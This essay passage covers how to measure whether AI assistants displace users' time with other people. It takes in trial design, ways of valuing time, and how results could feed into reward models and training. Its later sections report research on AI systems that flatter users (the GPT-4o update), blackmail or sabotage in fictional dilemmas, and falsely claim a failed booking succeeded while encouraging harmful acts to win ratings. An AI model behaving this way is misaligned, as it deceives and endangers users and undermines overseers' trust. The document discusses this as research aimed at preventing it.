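Full deactivation changes people's use the most, so a study of it needs the fewest participants. Suppose a company recruits adults who use its assistant for an average of 30 minutes a day, and deactivation cuts that by 85%. If a fifth of the lost time goes to socializing, people will socialize for about 5 minutes more a day.

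Detecting a 5-minute difference takes 6,272 people per group if each keeps one diary and the SD is 100 minutes. (The earlier examples used 40 minutes, but single days can vary more, since many people see nobody on a Tuesday and spend all Saturday with friends.) More diaries from each person average out some of this variation. With $m$ diaries each, the number needed per group is

$$n_m = n_1\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right),$$

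where $n_1$ is the number needed with one diary and $\rho$ is the correlation between two days in the same person's life. Here are the results if $\rho$ is 0.3:

| Diaries per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 during the trial | 6,272 |
| 4 during the trial | 2,979 |
| 8 during the trial | 2,430 |
| 8 during the trial and 4 beforehand | 1,242 |

The design in the last row also uses the earlier diaries to adjust for how much each person already socialized. It needs between about 1,000 and 1,300 people per group for any $\rho$ between 0.1 and 0.5. The range is narrow because the earlier diaries are more informative when a person's days are alike, and averaging over eight days helps more when they differ.

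If 15% of participants drop out, the trial needs about 1,460 people per group. It could run as follows.

1. **Planning.** A university team designs the trial, gets approval from an ethics board and publicly registers its plan. The plan names the main outcome (minutes of socializing) and the smallest effect the trial should be able to detect (5 minutes).
2. **Consent.** The company invites a random sample of adult users, with extra invitations for heavy users. The consent form explains that participants will give up AI assistants for either one day or four weeks, and lists the usage data the company will share.
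3. **Baseline.** For two weeks, people use AI as usual and keep four diaries, including one on a weekend.
4. **Assignment.** The university team randomly assigns everyone who completed the baseline. People who find the diaries too much work will mostly have left by then, so they can't make the two groups different.
5. **Deactivation.** Half give up AI for four weeks and half for only the first day. Both groups keep eight diaries on the same days, none of them the first day, and report each week how often they asked someone for help.
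6. **Follow-up.** A month later, everyone keeps two more diaries. With participants' permission, the company also shares three months of usage records, which will show whether people went back to their old habits.
7. **Publication.** The university team publishes the results within six months, whatever they are.

Both groups should earn the same amount, for example $10 for each of the 14 diaries and $160 for giving up AI for their assigned period. Unequal bonuses may have caused the uneven dropout in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Paying the $160 at the end also prevents participants from spending it during the trial, for example on dinners with friends. At $300 per person, payments would total about $880,000.

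A company's greatest advantage is in recruitment. The 2020 Facebook trial got one participant for every 530 people invited. At that rate, finding 2,920 participants would take about 1.5 million invitations. That is a lot for a university, but Google's Gemini app has more than 900 million monthly users.

The result would still be imprecise. If the trial found a 5-minute increase, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5 to 8.5 minutes, so the diversion ratio for socializing could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many people. The same diaries would also provide estimates for television and sleep, but those would be uncertain too.

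### Rivals and private lives

Participants may switch to another assistant, and a browser extension like the one Zhao and colleagues used can't detect all of this switching on phones. A company trial should therefore also limit assistant apps on phones and ask participants about their use of AI built into search engines and office software, which is harder to block.

The university should manage the blocking and the payments. It would look bad for a company to pay people to stop using its competitors' products, even if it also paid them to stop using its own. Data on how much its users rely on competitors would also be commercially valuable, and participants did not agree to help with market research.

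Diaries contain more private information than most chat records. They can show that someone stopped sleeping at home or spends every Thursday at a clinic, and they describe partners and friends who never agreed to take part. Participants can record "friend" or "colleague" instead of a name, and broad types of place instead of addresses. The university can keep the diaries and link them to usage records with a random code, so the company sees only results for groups.

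The trial doesn't need the text of anyone's conversations, because times and durations are enough to calculate diversion ratios. If the researchers want to know what people used the assistant for, they can store only topic labels, much as Phang and colleagues stored only the output of their classifiers.

Publishing the data safely would be harder. Before Anthropic released data from its work with outside researchers in 2026, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users, and they couldn't. But those data were summaries of groups of conversations. A former partner could recognize someone from the pattern in their fourteen diaries. The university should let other researchers analyse the diaries on a secure system instead of posting them online.

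### People who need the assistant

Taking away an assistant can harm people who use it to read documents they can't see, keep track of medication or get through a bad night. The researchers should screen for such uses before assignment, let anyone return to AI immediately without losing their diary payments, and have an independent committee watch for signs of distress.

Screening makes the trial safer but less informative. People who rely on an assistant for emotional support might gain or lose more than anyone else without it, and researchers can't learn which if the trial excludes them. A smaller study could let them choose a modest reduction, such as no AI after midnight, with a clinician available throughout. For people who need AI at work, it may be enough to let them pick, before random assignment, four weeks without a major deadline.

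Children and teenagers should not be in the first trial. They would need a parent's permission as well as their own agreement, and their diaries might include things they wouldn't want a parent to read. Some will have told the company they are adults, so the researchers should check participants' ages.

Results for adults may not apply to teenagers. In Anthropic's survey, people aged 18 to 24 reported the largest fall in how capable they felt and scored lowest on intentional use. If a company already plans to introduce stricter night-time limits for teenagers, it could randomly choose which regions get them a few weeks early. Researchers could then compare teenagers' sleep between regions without taking away help that a teenager depends on or delaying the limits past the planned date.

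### Who controls the answer?

A company that sells an AI assistant would rather not find that the assistant replaces time with friends, and it could avoid that result without falsifying anything. It could run a trial with 100 people per group, which would almost certainly miss a 5-minute change in socializing, and truthfully report that it found no significant effect. It could also measure twenty outcomes and publish only the three that look good.

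Preregistration makes both harder, because anyone can compare the published results with the original plan. The plan should include the sample size and every outcome, and the company should promise to report confidence intervals as well as whether each result was significant. The company would also have to register its pilots, because otherwise it could quietly run one first and go ahead only if it liked the result.

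Using established questionnaires also gives readers less reason to suspect that a company chose questions that suit it. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher quoted by Faisal, said it would have been "fairly easy" for Anthropic to use validated measures in its survey. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist, noted the company's conflict of interest but thought its findings were consistent with his own observations.

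Outside researchers can reduce the conflict further if they are independent enough. In 2026 Anthropic let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies of Claude conversations, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the work for accuracy, user privacy, confidential business information and information that might help people break its rules, but the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed it.

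Anthropic still kept considerable control. It chose groups it already had relationships with, and its staff made the final decision about which data to share. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study and gave the researchers brief reasons. They also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading results. Their suspicion may well have been right, but the Oxford group couldn't check it because they couldn't read the conversations.

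The arrangement would also need to change to support a trial of displacement. The researchers received only summaries, and each study drew a new sample of conversations, so nobody could follow a person over time. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive. In a trial, participants could consent to share their own records, so the university could link each person's use to their diaries. The contract should give the university control of the random assignment and set a deadline for the company's review, so that the company can't delay a result by prolonging its review. Meta accepted similar limits on its control in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram trials.

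A single company can't fix every problem by giving up control of a trial, because it still decides whether the trial happens. Several companies could pay into a common fund and let an independent panel choose the researchers and the questions. If participants agreed, each company could also tell the university how many minutes they spent using its assistant. The researchers would then know if someone who had given up ChatGPT was using Claude on their phone.

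## When is displacement a loss?

Suppose a company runs the trial and finds that people spend 12 more minutes in conversation for each hour of AI use removed, a diversion ratio of 0.20. The company still won't know whether its assistant does any harm, because the ratio for the displaced activity is the same whether the assistant replaces an hour of tedious form-filling or an hour with a friend.

To call replacing one activity with another a loss, someone has to judge the value of both activities. They could go by how people feel during each one, how much people would pay or accept to change how they spend the time, whether people endorse the pattern on reflection, or whether the pattern serves needs such as sleep, skill and relationships. These standards often lead to different conclusions.

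### How the time feels

In *National Time Accounting*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) proposed judging time by how people feel during it. Interviewers picked three random 15-minute stretches of a person's previous day and asked how happy, stressed, sad or in pain the person had felt, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers counted a stretch as unpleasant if stress, sadness or pain scored higher than happiness. The share of unpleasant time, called the U-index, averaged 18.6%.

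The measure depends only on which feeling was strongest, so it doesn't matter if one person gives higher numbers than another. It also lets people judge their own day, whereas older time accounts relied on researchers to decide what counts as enjoyable. By this measure, socializing was unpleasant 13.5% of the time, television 18.1% and household management 27.9%.

But education was unpleasant 32.3% of the time and caring for adults 33.8%. By this standard, a student would be better off if an assistant led them to swap an hour of study for an hour of television. The benefits of studying come later, in other activities, and research lasting a few weeks would miss them. Asking how meaningful an activity felt would help, because meaningful activities can be unpleasant and pleasant ones can lack meaning. However, *The Measure Matters* (Dolan, Kudrna and Stone, 2016) found that Americans' ratings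 of their lives were more closely related to their good and bad feelings than to how meaningful their activities felt.

It is also unclear whether spending more time in pleasant activities makes people happier overall. *The duration of daily activities has no impact* (Henwood, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2022) found that people who spent longer in happier activities did not report being happier overall. However, the fault may lie in asking people to rate their overall happiness. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people largely ignore how long an experience lasted when they look back on it.

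### What people would pay

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each of roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen payment between $1 and $500. They estimated that users would want $124.50 on average, but that half would accept about $11.

Prices can reflect things that momentary feelings leave out. A student may pay for a course she hates because she wants the qualification. The payment a user would ask for to give up an assistant should also reflect what the assistant displaces, since someone who expects a better evening without it has no reason to ask for much.

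People asked how much money they would want to give up an assistant need to know what they would do instead and how it would turn out, and they may not. In the essay experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who had worked without AI overestimated AI's effect on their later test scores more than sixfold. A high price can also be a sign of dependence. A programmer who has forgotten how to work without an assistant might demand more to give it up than one who never needed it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out addiction and lost expertise, and that respondents did not have to act on their answers.

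### What people endorse

People sometimes choose things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives the example of a guest who keeps emptying a bowl of snacks. The host refills it, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. The paper treats the guest's long-run preference as the real one. The phone users who cut their use once they could set their own limits seem to have been in a similar position.

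Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, accepts reliance on AI that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the same help could be a problem for someone who has said they want to improve. This standard is useful because it can distinguish between two people who record the same amount of time with an assistant.

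Interviews offer some evidence of what people would endorse. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked to 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025, and Claude sorted their answers by what each person most wanted. Of these users, 11.1% most wanted time away from work and chores for family, friends, hobbies or rest. Roughly a third wanted AI to make room in their lives more generally, by giving them more time, money or mental energy. One worker in Colombia had been able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks, and a freelancer in Japan wanted to read more books.

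These people were active users who chose to be interviewed, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries. People who had given up on AI, or never tried it, might want something else. The interviews also record what people want time for, which may differ from how they spend it. Half of the participants mentioned saving time as a benefit, but 18% described illusory gains, for instance because checking the AI's work took time or expectations at work had risen.

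The main difficulty with endorsement is that it depends on when and how someone asks. Many participants began by talking about productivity and mentioned family only when the interviewer asked what the productivity was for. The question may have brought out what they really cared about, or just the answer that sounded best. Reflection can also come too late. A user in South Korea had talked to Claude instead of to a friend during a difficult period, lost the friend, and now called it a stupid choice. Asking again later would help. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve people's wellbeing, lists less regret among the outcomes that may appear only days or weeks after a conversation.

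### What people need

Some losses are too gradual for people to feel, put a value on or regret at the time. Someone who sleeps 15 minutes less each night may feel fine every evening, and someone may not notice that a skill has faded until they need it. The best way to catch such losses is to check directly whether people still sleep enough, can still do things for themselves and still have people to turn to.

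This standard can conflict with how people feel. When participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues gave up AI for two weeks, they became less lonely, but their emotional state did not measurably change. A company that judged its assistant by users' moods would have missed the effect on loneliness.

The problem is that someone has to list the needs and decide how much of each is enough. People differ in how much company they want, and there is no agreed way to weigh sleep against friendship. A new parent who loses sleep caring for a baby, for example, hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

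### A ledger for twenty minutes

The ledger below compares what the assistant displaced with the time spent on the assistant, using the 20 minutes from the first example of a usage cap. Suppose the web search was for help with a tax form. The unpleasant minutes for the first three activities are based on rounded figures from Krueger and colleagues (18%, 28% for household management, and 14%), and everything else is invented.

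| Activity | Minutes | Unpleasant minutes | Value to the user | Endorses the swap? | Minutes that serve a need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 8 | 1.44 | $0.40 | Yes | 0 |
| Searching for help with a form | 5 | 1.40 | −$0.25 | Yes | 0 |
| Talking to a friend | 4 | 0.56 | $0.80 | No | 4 |
| Sleep | 3 | 0 | $0.30 | No | 3 |
| Total displaced | 20 | 3.40 | $1.25 | Yes for 13 minutes, no for 7 | 7 |
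| Using the assistant | 20 | 2.40 | $1.75 | | 2 |

An activity's value is the smallest payment the user would accept to miss it. The form has a negative value because the user would pay 25 cents to avoid it.

The assistant is a gain if we judge by feelings, because it spares the user one unpleasant minute. It is also a gain of 50 cents by the user's own prices. It is a loss if we judge by needs, because it takes away 7 minutes of sleep and friendship and adds only 2 minutes of learning. The user's considered view falls between these, since they are happy to lose the television and the form but want the conversation and the sleep back.

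The verdicts also depend on what happens during the 20 minutes with the assistant. If more than 17% of that time were unpleasant, the gain in feelings would become a loss. If the user spent more than 7 minutes of it learning something, the needs verdict would reverse too. Researchers studying displacement therefore have to find out how people feel while they use the assistant, what they get from it, and what they would otherwise have done.

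Averages for a whole activity may also poorly reflect the particular minutes that are displaced. Cutting four minutes from a rambling hour-long phone call may be no loss, but a four-minute call could be the only conversation someone has that day.

### The friend who isn't asked

The ledger covers only the user, but the four minutes of conversation also involved the friend, who may have enjoyed being useful or may be glad to be interrupted less. A colleague who used to answer eight questions a week could easily feel both.

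Losses can also affect people with no connection to the user. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), students described turning to AI instead of classmates. When they did ask a classmate, the classmate sometimes passed on an AI's answer or told them to ask the AI. Students who didn't use AI lost support too, because the habit of helping one another had weakened. These are students' own accounts, so they are better evidence of how this can happen than of how common it is.

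### A product people wish nobody had

When a habit weakens for everyone, people may keep using a product they would rather nobody had. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Once everyone else uses the product, each person is better off using it too, but many would be even better off if it didn't exist.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports updated figures from an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, using real money. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the app for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but only $39 if other students at their university were asked to leave too. They would pay $24 to have TikTok switched off for all participating students, including themselves. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users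 put a negative value on the app's existence. Their most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. Map apps showed no such pattern, which suggests that the students were not just hostile to technology.

This is a serious problem for the payment standard, because the usual question measures the equivalent of the $55. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to give up AI while everyone else kept it. A deactivation trial that takes the assistant away from one person at a time has the same limitation.

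It isn't clear how far AI assistants are a trap, in the sense that people use them because others do but would prefer that nobody did. The best evidence concerns schoolwork. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), parents of teenagers said how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. They offered over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. Yet 44% would have preferred that no students be allowed to use AI. Some parents also read about a study in which students who had learned with AI did worse once they lost access to it. Of these parents, 57% preferred that no students be allowed to use AI, but they were willing to pay just as much for the subscription.

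Students compete for grades, so one child's use of an assistant can put another at a disadvantage. Asking a chatbot about a rash doesn't disadvantage anyone else in this way. But a trap could form even without competition. If colleagues stop expecting questions, someone who would rather ask a person may turn to the assistant because asking a colleague has become awkward.

### Is it the company's business?

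A company that decides its users should be talking to friends is telling adults how to live. In Anthropic's interviews, 11.7% of people worried that AI was too restricted, including by paternalistic filtering, and 11.2% worried about wellbeing and dependency. A general rule can also be wrong for a particular person. One bereaved woman said she had no friends or family to confide in, so her conversations with Claude may not have displaced any with people.

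The charge of paternalism is stronger against judging people by a list of needs than against asking what they endorse, which lets them judge for themselves. It still has some force in the second case. Anthropic's constitution warns against paternalism, but it also lets Claude act on a reasonable inference that dependence isn't in someone's interest, and that inference could be wrong.

Protecting other people, such as a user's friends or classmates, from losses isn't paternalism towards the user. Bursztyn and colleagues show that a collective trap can arise even among fully rational people with perfect self-control, so a company or government could help them escape without claiming to know better than they do. It would still be overriding some people, since about 40% of TikTok users did not put a negative value on the app.

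A company that measures displacement doesn't have to act on it. It could publish what the assistant replaces and let people draw their own conclusions. This is the easiest response to defend because it restricts nobody, but it may not be enough where there is a trap. The parents who learned about the risks changed their minds about AI in schools but not about how much they would pay for it.

### The few who lose most

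Even if everyone agreed on a standard, an average could hide serious losses for some users. Suppose an assistant gives 95% of its users 2 more minutes of conversation a day and takes half an hour a day from the other 5%. On average, users gain 0.4 minutes a day. But for some of the 5%, that half hour may have been most of their contact with other people, so a lost minute could matter more to them than a gained minute does to the others.

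Such losses could also last. In *Living with AI Companions*, people who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey were more likely to still be using them a year later. The odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity.

A trial can compare how many people in each group fall below a floor that the researchers set in advance, such as speaking to someone on at least half of their diary days, though it can't identify the individuals who lost out. If 6% of people with the assistant and 3% of people without it fell below that floor, the average might barely differ, but the assistant would have doubled the share of people who were isolated. Detecting that difference takes about 745 people per group, fewer than the 1,242 needed in the trial described earlier. Detecting a rarer harm, such as one that rises from 0.5% to 1% of people, takes about 4,700 per group.

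## How could the results change what a model is trained to do?

If a trial found that an assistant doubled the share of users who speak to nobody on most days, the company could offer break reminders or limit use at night. It could also change how the model answers, but this is harder because developers train models on judgments of individual responses, and displacement appears weeks later, outside the chat.

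### What a reward model scores

A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text and then on examples of good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the criteria for scoring ChatGPT's responses, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

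Some scores usually come from a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. It gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}.$$

If A scores 0.3 points higher than B, people should choose it about 57% of the time.

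A man might ask an assistant how to tell his manager he has too much work. One response gives him a complete script, and another gives him a shorter script and suggests trying it out on a colleague who knows the manager. A rater can judge which response is clearer, but neither the rater nor the man, when he clicks the thumbs-up button, can tell whether he will stop asking colleagues for advice after a year of complete scripts.

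Preference training may encourage displacement, because raters will often prefer the response that leaves the user with nothing to ask anyone else. In the experiments with flattering chatbots, the version most people preferred also weakened their preference for advice from friends and family.

### Checks before release

The simplest way to use displacement results is to hold back any model that does badly, without changing how models are trained. Such a check can fail, as it did at OpenAI in April 2025. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

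The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which gives some randomly chosen users a new version and compares them with users of the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. None of the release tests had measured sycophancy.

Displacement would therefore have to be measured separately, for example by adding the weekly question about asking other people for help to the A/B test. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,270 people per group, which is easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

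Time is a bigger obstacle, because people may take longer to change whom they ask for help than a company takes to update its model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. It could keep a small random group on the old model for several months after each release. But companies often keep updating the product during long experiments, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The comparison then measures the effect of a series of changes, and it may be hard to tell which one mattered.

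OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B results look good. In May 2025 its release checks did not yet include its research on emotional reliance, but that October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Such tests examine what the model writes to someone who seems too attached to it. They can catch a response that encourages the attachment, but they don't measure whether users see less of their friends.

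How a company defines success also matters. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they leave having done what they came for. This removes one incentive to take up people's time. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who used to ask colleagues for help and now asks ChatGPT every morning would count as a success on both measures.

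### Written principles

A company can also tell the model what to do. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution that already covers some forms of displacement. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people come back because Claude adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. In conversations about suicide or self-harm, Anthropic wants Claude to point people towards helplines, professionals, or friends and family where possible.

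Trial results could make the principles used to train a model more specific. If a trial found that an assistant mostly replaced questions to colleagues, a principle could say that the model should mention that a colleague might help when the question is about the user's own workplace, but not when it is about a recipe. It is also easier to write exceptions into a principle than into a score, such as an exception for a user who has already said that their colleagues are the problem.

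Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. It is unclear how far principles taught in one kind of conversation carry over to others.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone or sabotage research to reach its goal. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

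Training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked as well as training on near-copies of the test, and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

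Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, he says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both accounts can be right. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training methods generalize better than others, but even their better results come from a limited set of tests on older models. Lindsey's assessment is more recent and covers more kinds of behaviour, so it is a better guide to what a company should expect by default.

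Displacement may also be a harder case than blackmail. Blackmailing someone is a recognizable choice, but displacement can result from many helpful answers, none of which is wrong by itself. I expect a written principle to change a model's response to "you're the only one I talk to" much more than its response to a question about a spreadsheet.

### Test conversations

Companies can check for displacement with simulated conversations. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write scoring guides for complex conversations with several turns. A set of test conversations about displacement could include a new employee who asks the assistant about office customs every day, and someone who cancels dinner with a friend to keep chatting.

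The set should also include people for whom a referral would be unhelpful, such as someone who has nobody to ask or someone who has just explained why they can't trust their sister. Otherwise a model could get full marks by ending every answer with advice to talk to a friend.

A good score is useful only if it predicts what happens to real users. The company could test this by randomly assigning users to versions of the model with different scores. If the versions with better scores don't displace less of users' contact with other people, the test is measuring how polite the model is, not how it affects users' lives.

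Training on the test conversations would make them less informative. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of their dilemmas lowered misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. A company that trained on near-copies of its displacement test could likewise end up with a model that scored better but replaced just as much of people's lives. It would need to keep some conversations out of training, and these should differ from the training conversations in more than their wording.

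### Adding later outcomes to the reward

The most direct option is to reward the model for what happens to users later. Training can't wait three months for each score, so an AI company would have to predict the outcome. It could use the surrogate index, which predicts a slow outcome from several measures available early. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed this method in 2019.

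1. Randomly assign consenting users to versions of the assistant that behave differently, for example in how often they suggest asking another person.
2. Record early signals over the first two weeks, such as late-night use and answers to a short survey. In the third month, count each person's welcome conversations, meaning conversations with other people that they were glad to have had.
3. Fit a model that predicts the later count $Y$ from the early signals $S$ and what the researchers knew about each person beforehand, $W$. This prediction, $\mu(S,W) = E[Y \mid S,W]$, is the surrogate index.
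4. Test a new version for two weeks, and estimate its long-term effect as the difference in the average index between people who have it ($A=1$) and people who don't ($A=0$):

$$\hat\tau = E[\mu(S,W) \mid A=1] - E[\mu(S,W) \mid A=0].$$

5. Estimate how much each response contributes to the predicted outcome, $v(x,y)$, and add it to the reward with a weight $\lambda$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \lambda\, v(x,y).$$

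6. Train the model on the new reward, then run another three-month trial to see whether welcome conversations actually increase.

Online companies already use versions of the first four steps to predict outcomes such as revenue. Step 5 is new. It has to turn a surrogate index's prediction about a person into the score for a response that reinforcement learning needs.

For the man with too much work, suppose the complete script has a preference score of 2.0 and the shorter script with the suggested colleague has 1.7. Suppose also that, compared with giving a standard answer 100 times, giving the complete script would lead to 0.4 fewer welcome conversations and giving the shorter one would lead to 0.2 more. Then $v$ is −0.4 for the complete script and +0.2 for the shorter one.

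| Weight λ | Complete script | Shorter script and colleague | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.70 | Complete script |
| 0.2 | 1.92 | 1.74 | Complete script |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.80 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.90 | Shorter script and colleague |

The responses tie when $\lambda$ equals the gap in preference scores divided by the gap in predicted outcomes, here 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. When $\lambda$ is higher, training favours the response that people like slightly less. No trial can settle how much immediate satisfaction to give up for a welcome conversation, which is what choosing $\lambda$ decides.

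### What the prediction has to get right

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. The first is that nothing except the version people had explains the differences between the groups in the new experiment, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that once we know the early signals and people's characteristics, also knowing which version they had doesn't help us predict the outcome. The third, comparability, is that the early signals predict the outcome in the new experiment in the same way as in the data used to fit the index.

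The surrogacy assumption is hard to believe for displacement. A new version of the assistant might leave measurements from the first two weeks unchanged but gradually lead people to stop asking colleagues. Sigerson and colleagues also note that a permanent change to a product keeps affecting people after the early measurements end, which violates the classical form of the assumption.

Companies often fit the index to historical records instead of experiments, as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes. This is cheaper, but two things in the records may be correlated only because they share a cause. For example, shift work may lead people both to chat late at night and to have few welcome conversations. The index would then reward the model for discouraging late chats, even if this gave nobody more company. In a 21-month study of advertising on the music service Pandora, cited by Sigerson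 and colleagues, methods based on ordinary records sometimes got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

An early signal can also improve while the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose a new version of the assistant asks people whether they plan to talk to someone about their problem. Among the 90% of users with plenty of friends, the share who say yes rises by 10 percentage points, but they would have talked to someone anyway. Among the 10% who are isolated, the share falls by 5 points, and each of them loses two welcome conversations a month. Across all users, the share who say yes rises by 8.5 points, while welcome conversations fall by 0.2 per user a month. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a change increases engagement among people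 who were unlikely to cancel a subscription and slightly reduces it among those who were likely to.

Experience at online companies suggests that such reversals are rare. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments at Netflix and found that launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of them. That is reassuring about ordinary product changes, but two months is short, and agreement can be high because most changes do very little.

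The known exceptions look more like displacement. They often involve content that appeals to people at first but serves them less well over time:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent up after a year |
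| Facebook removed quality measures from some users' rankings | Activity up after one month | Activity down after two years |

Sigerson and colleagues report all three. The outcomes were measures of use, which the companies recorded automatically. Welcome conversations take place outside the product, so a company would have much less data to detect a reversal.

Some evidence suggests that an index can guide decisions in addition to forecasting results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to choose how to target customers. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect on revenue were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen using only the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between index-based policies and policies based on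 the real outcome had little statistical power. Choosing a targeting policy also puts much less optimization pressure on a prediction than reinforcement learning does.

### Small effects and single responses

A change in how a model phrases its answers will usually affect people's lives much less than losing the model would, so detecting its effect takes a larger trial. The company trial described earlier needed about 1,240 people per group to detect 5 extra minutes of socializing a day. Detecting 1 extra minute would take 25 times as many people, or about 31,000 per group, and all of them would have to keep diaries.

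A company could try to learn from many smaller experiments, but chance can make a useless signal look good. Suppose two groups have identical assistants, and one happens to contain more sociable people. That group will have more contact in the first two weeks and again in the third month. Across hundreds of such experiments, early differences would predict later ones even if no version had any effect. To avoid this, Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each experiment's participants at random and measuring the early difference in one part and the later difference in the other, so that chance differences in the two parts are unrelated.

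They also point out that a company relying only on experiments to fit an index needs at least as many long experiments as the index has signals, and many companies have too few. The experts at the workshop generally preferred simple predictions. The best available was often the same outcome measured early, so counting welcome conversations in the second week might work better than an elaborate model of late-night messages.

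Measuring what a single response contributes is even harder. Suppose a new version adds three welcome conversations a month for someone who receives 300 responses in that time. Each response then adds an average of 0.01 conversations. If people's monthly totals have a standard deviation of 10, an experiment would need about 16 million people per group to detect the effect of changing one response. The company would have to compare whole versions over weeks and estimate each response's contribution from those results.

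Training on those estimates could easily reward the wrong behavior. If the better version gave shorter answers and also suggested asking a colleague more often, the comparison wouldn't show which change helped. Randomizing the two changes separately would show that, but a model's responses differ in thousands of ways, and a company can test only a few.

### When the measure becomes the target

A signal that predicts an outcome today may stop predicting it once a company rewards it. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company that finds that people who are active on day 7 are also active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications increase activity on day 7, but that activity no longer predicts who will be active on day 60.

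Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed is a warning for any company that wants to reward social contact. The company began favouring posts that were likely to start conversations between friends and family, and Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Facebook wanted more worthwhile contact but could count only responses, so the new ranking gave weight to comments, reactions and shares. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties turning to outrage because it drew more of these responses.

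People writing Facebook posts adapted to the measure, whereas an AI assistant's training process searches for responses that raise the score. If the index includes users' plans to see a friend, the model might learn to end every conversation by asking users whether they will call someone, and many of them will say yes to be polite.

Training could also teach a model to deceive users or encourage them to harm themselves, which is worse than empty politeness. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user knowing, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs,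 because they gave good ratings for encouragement.

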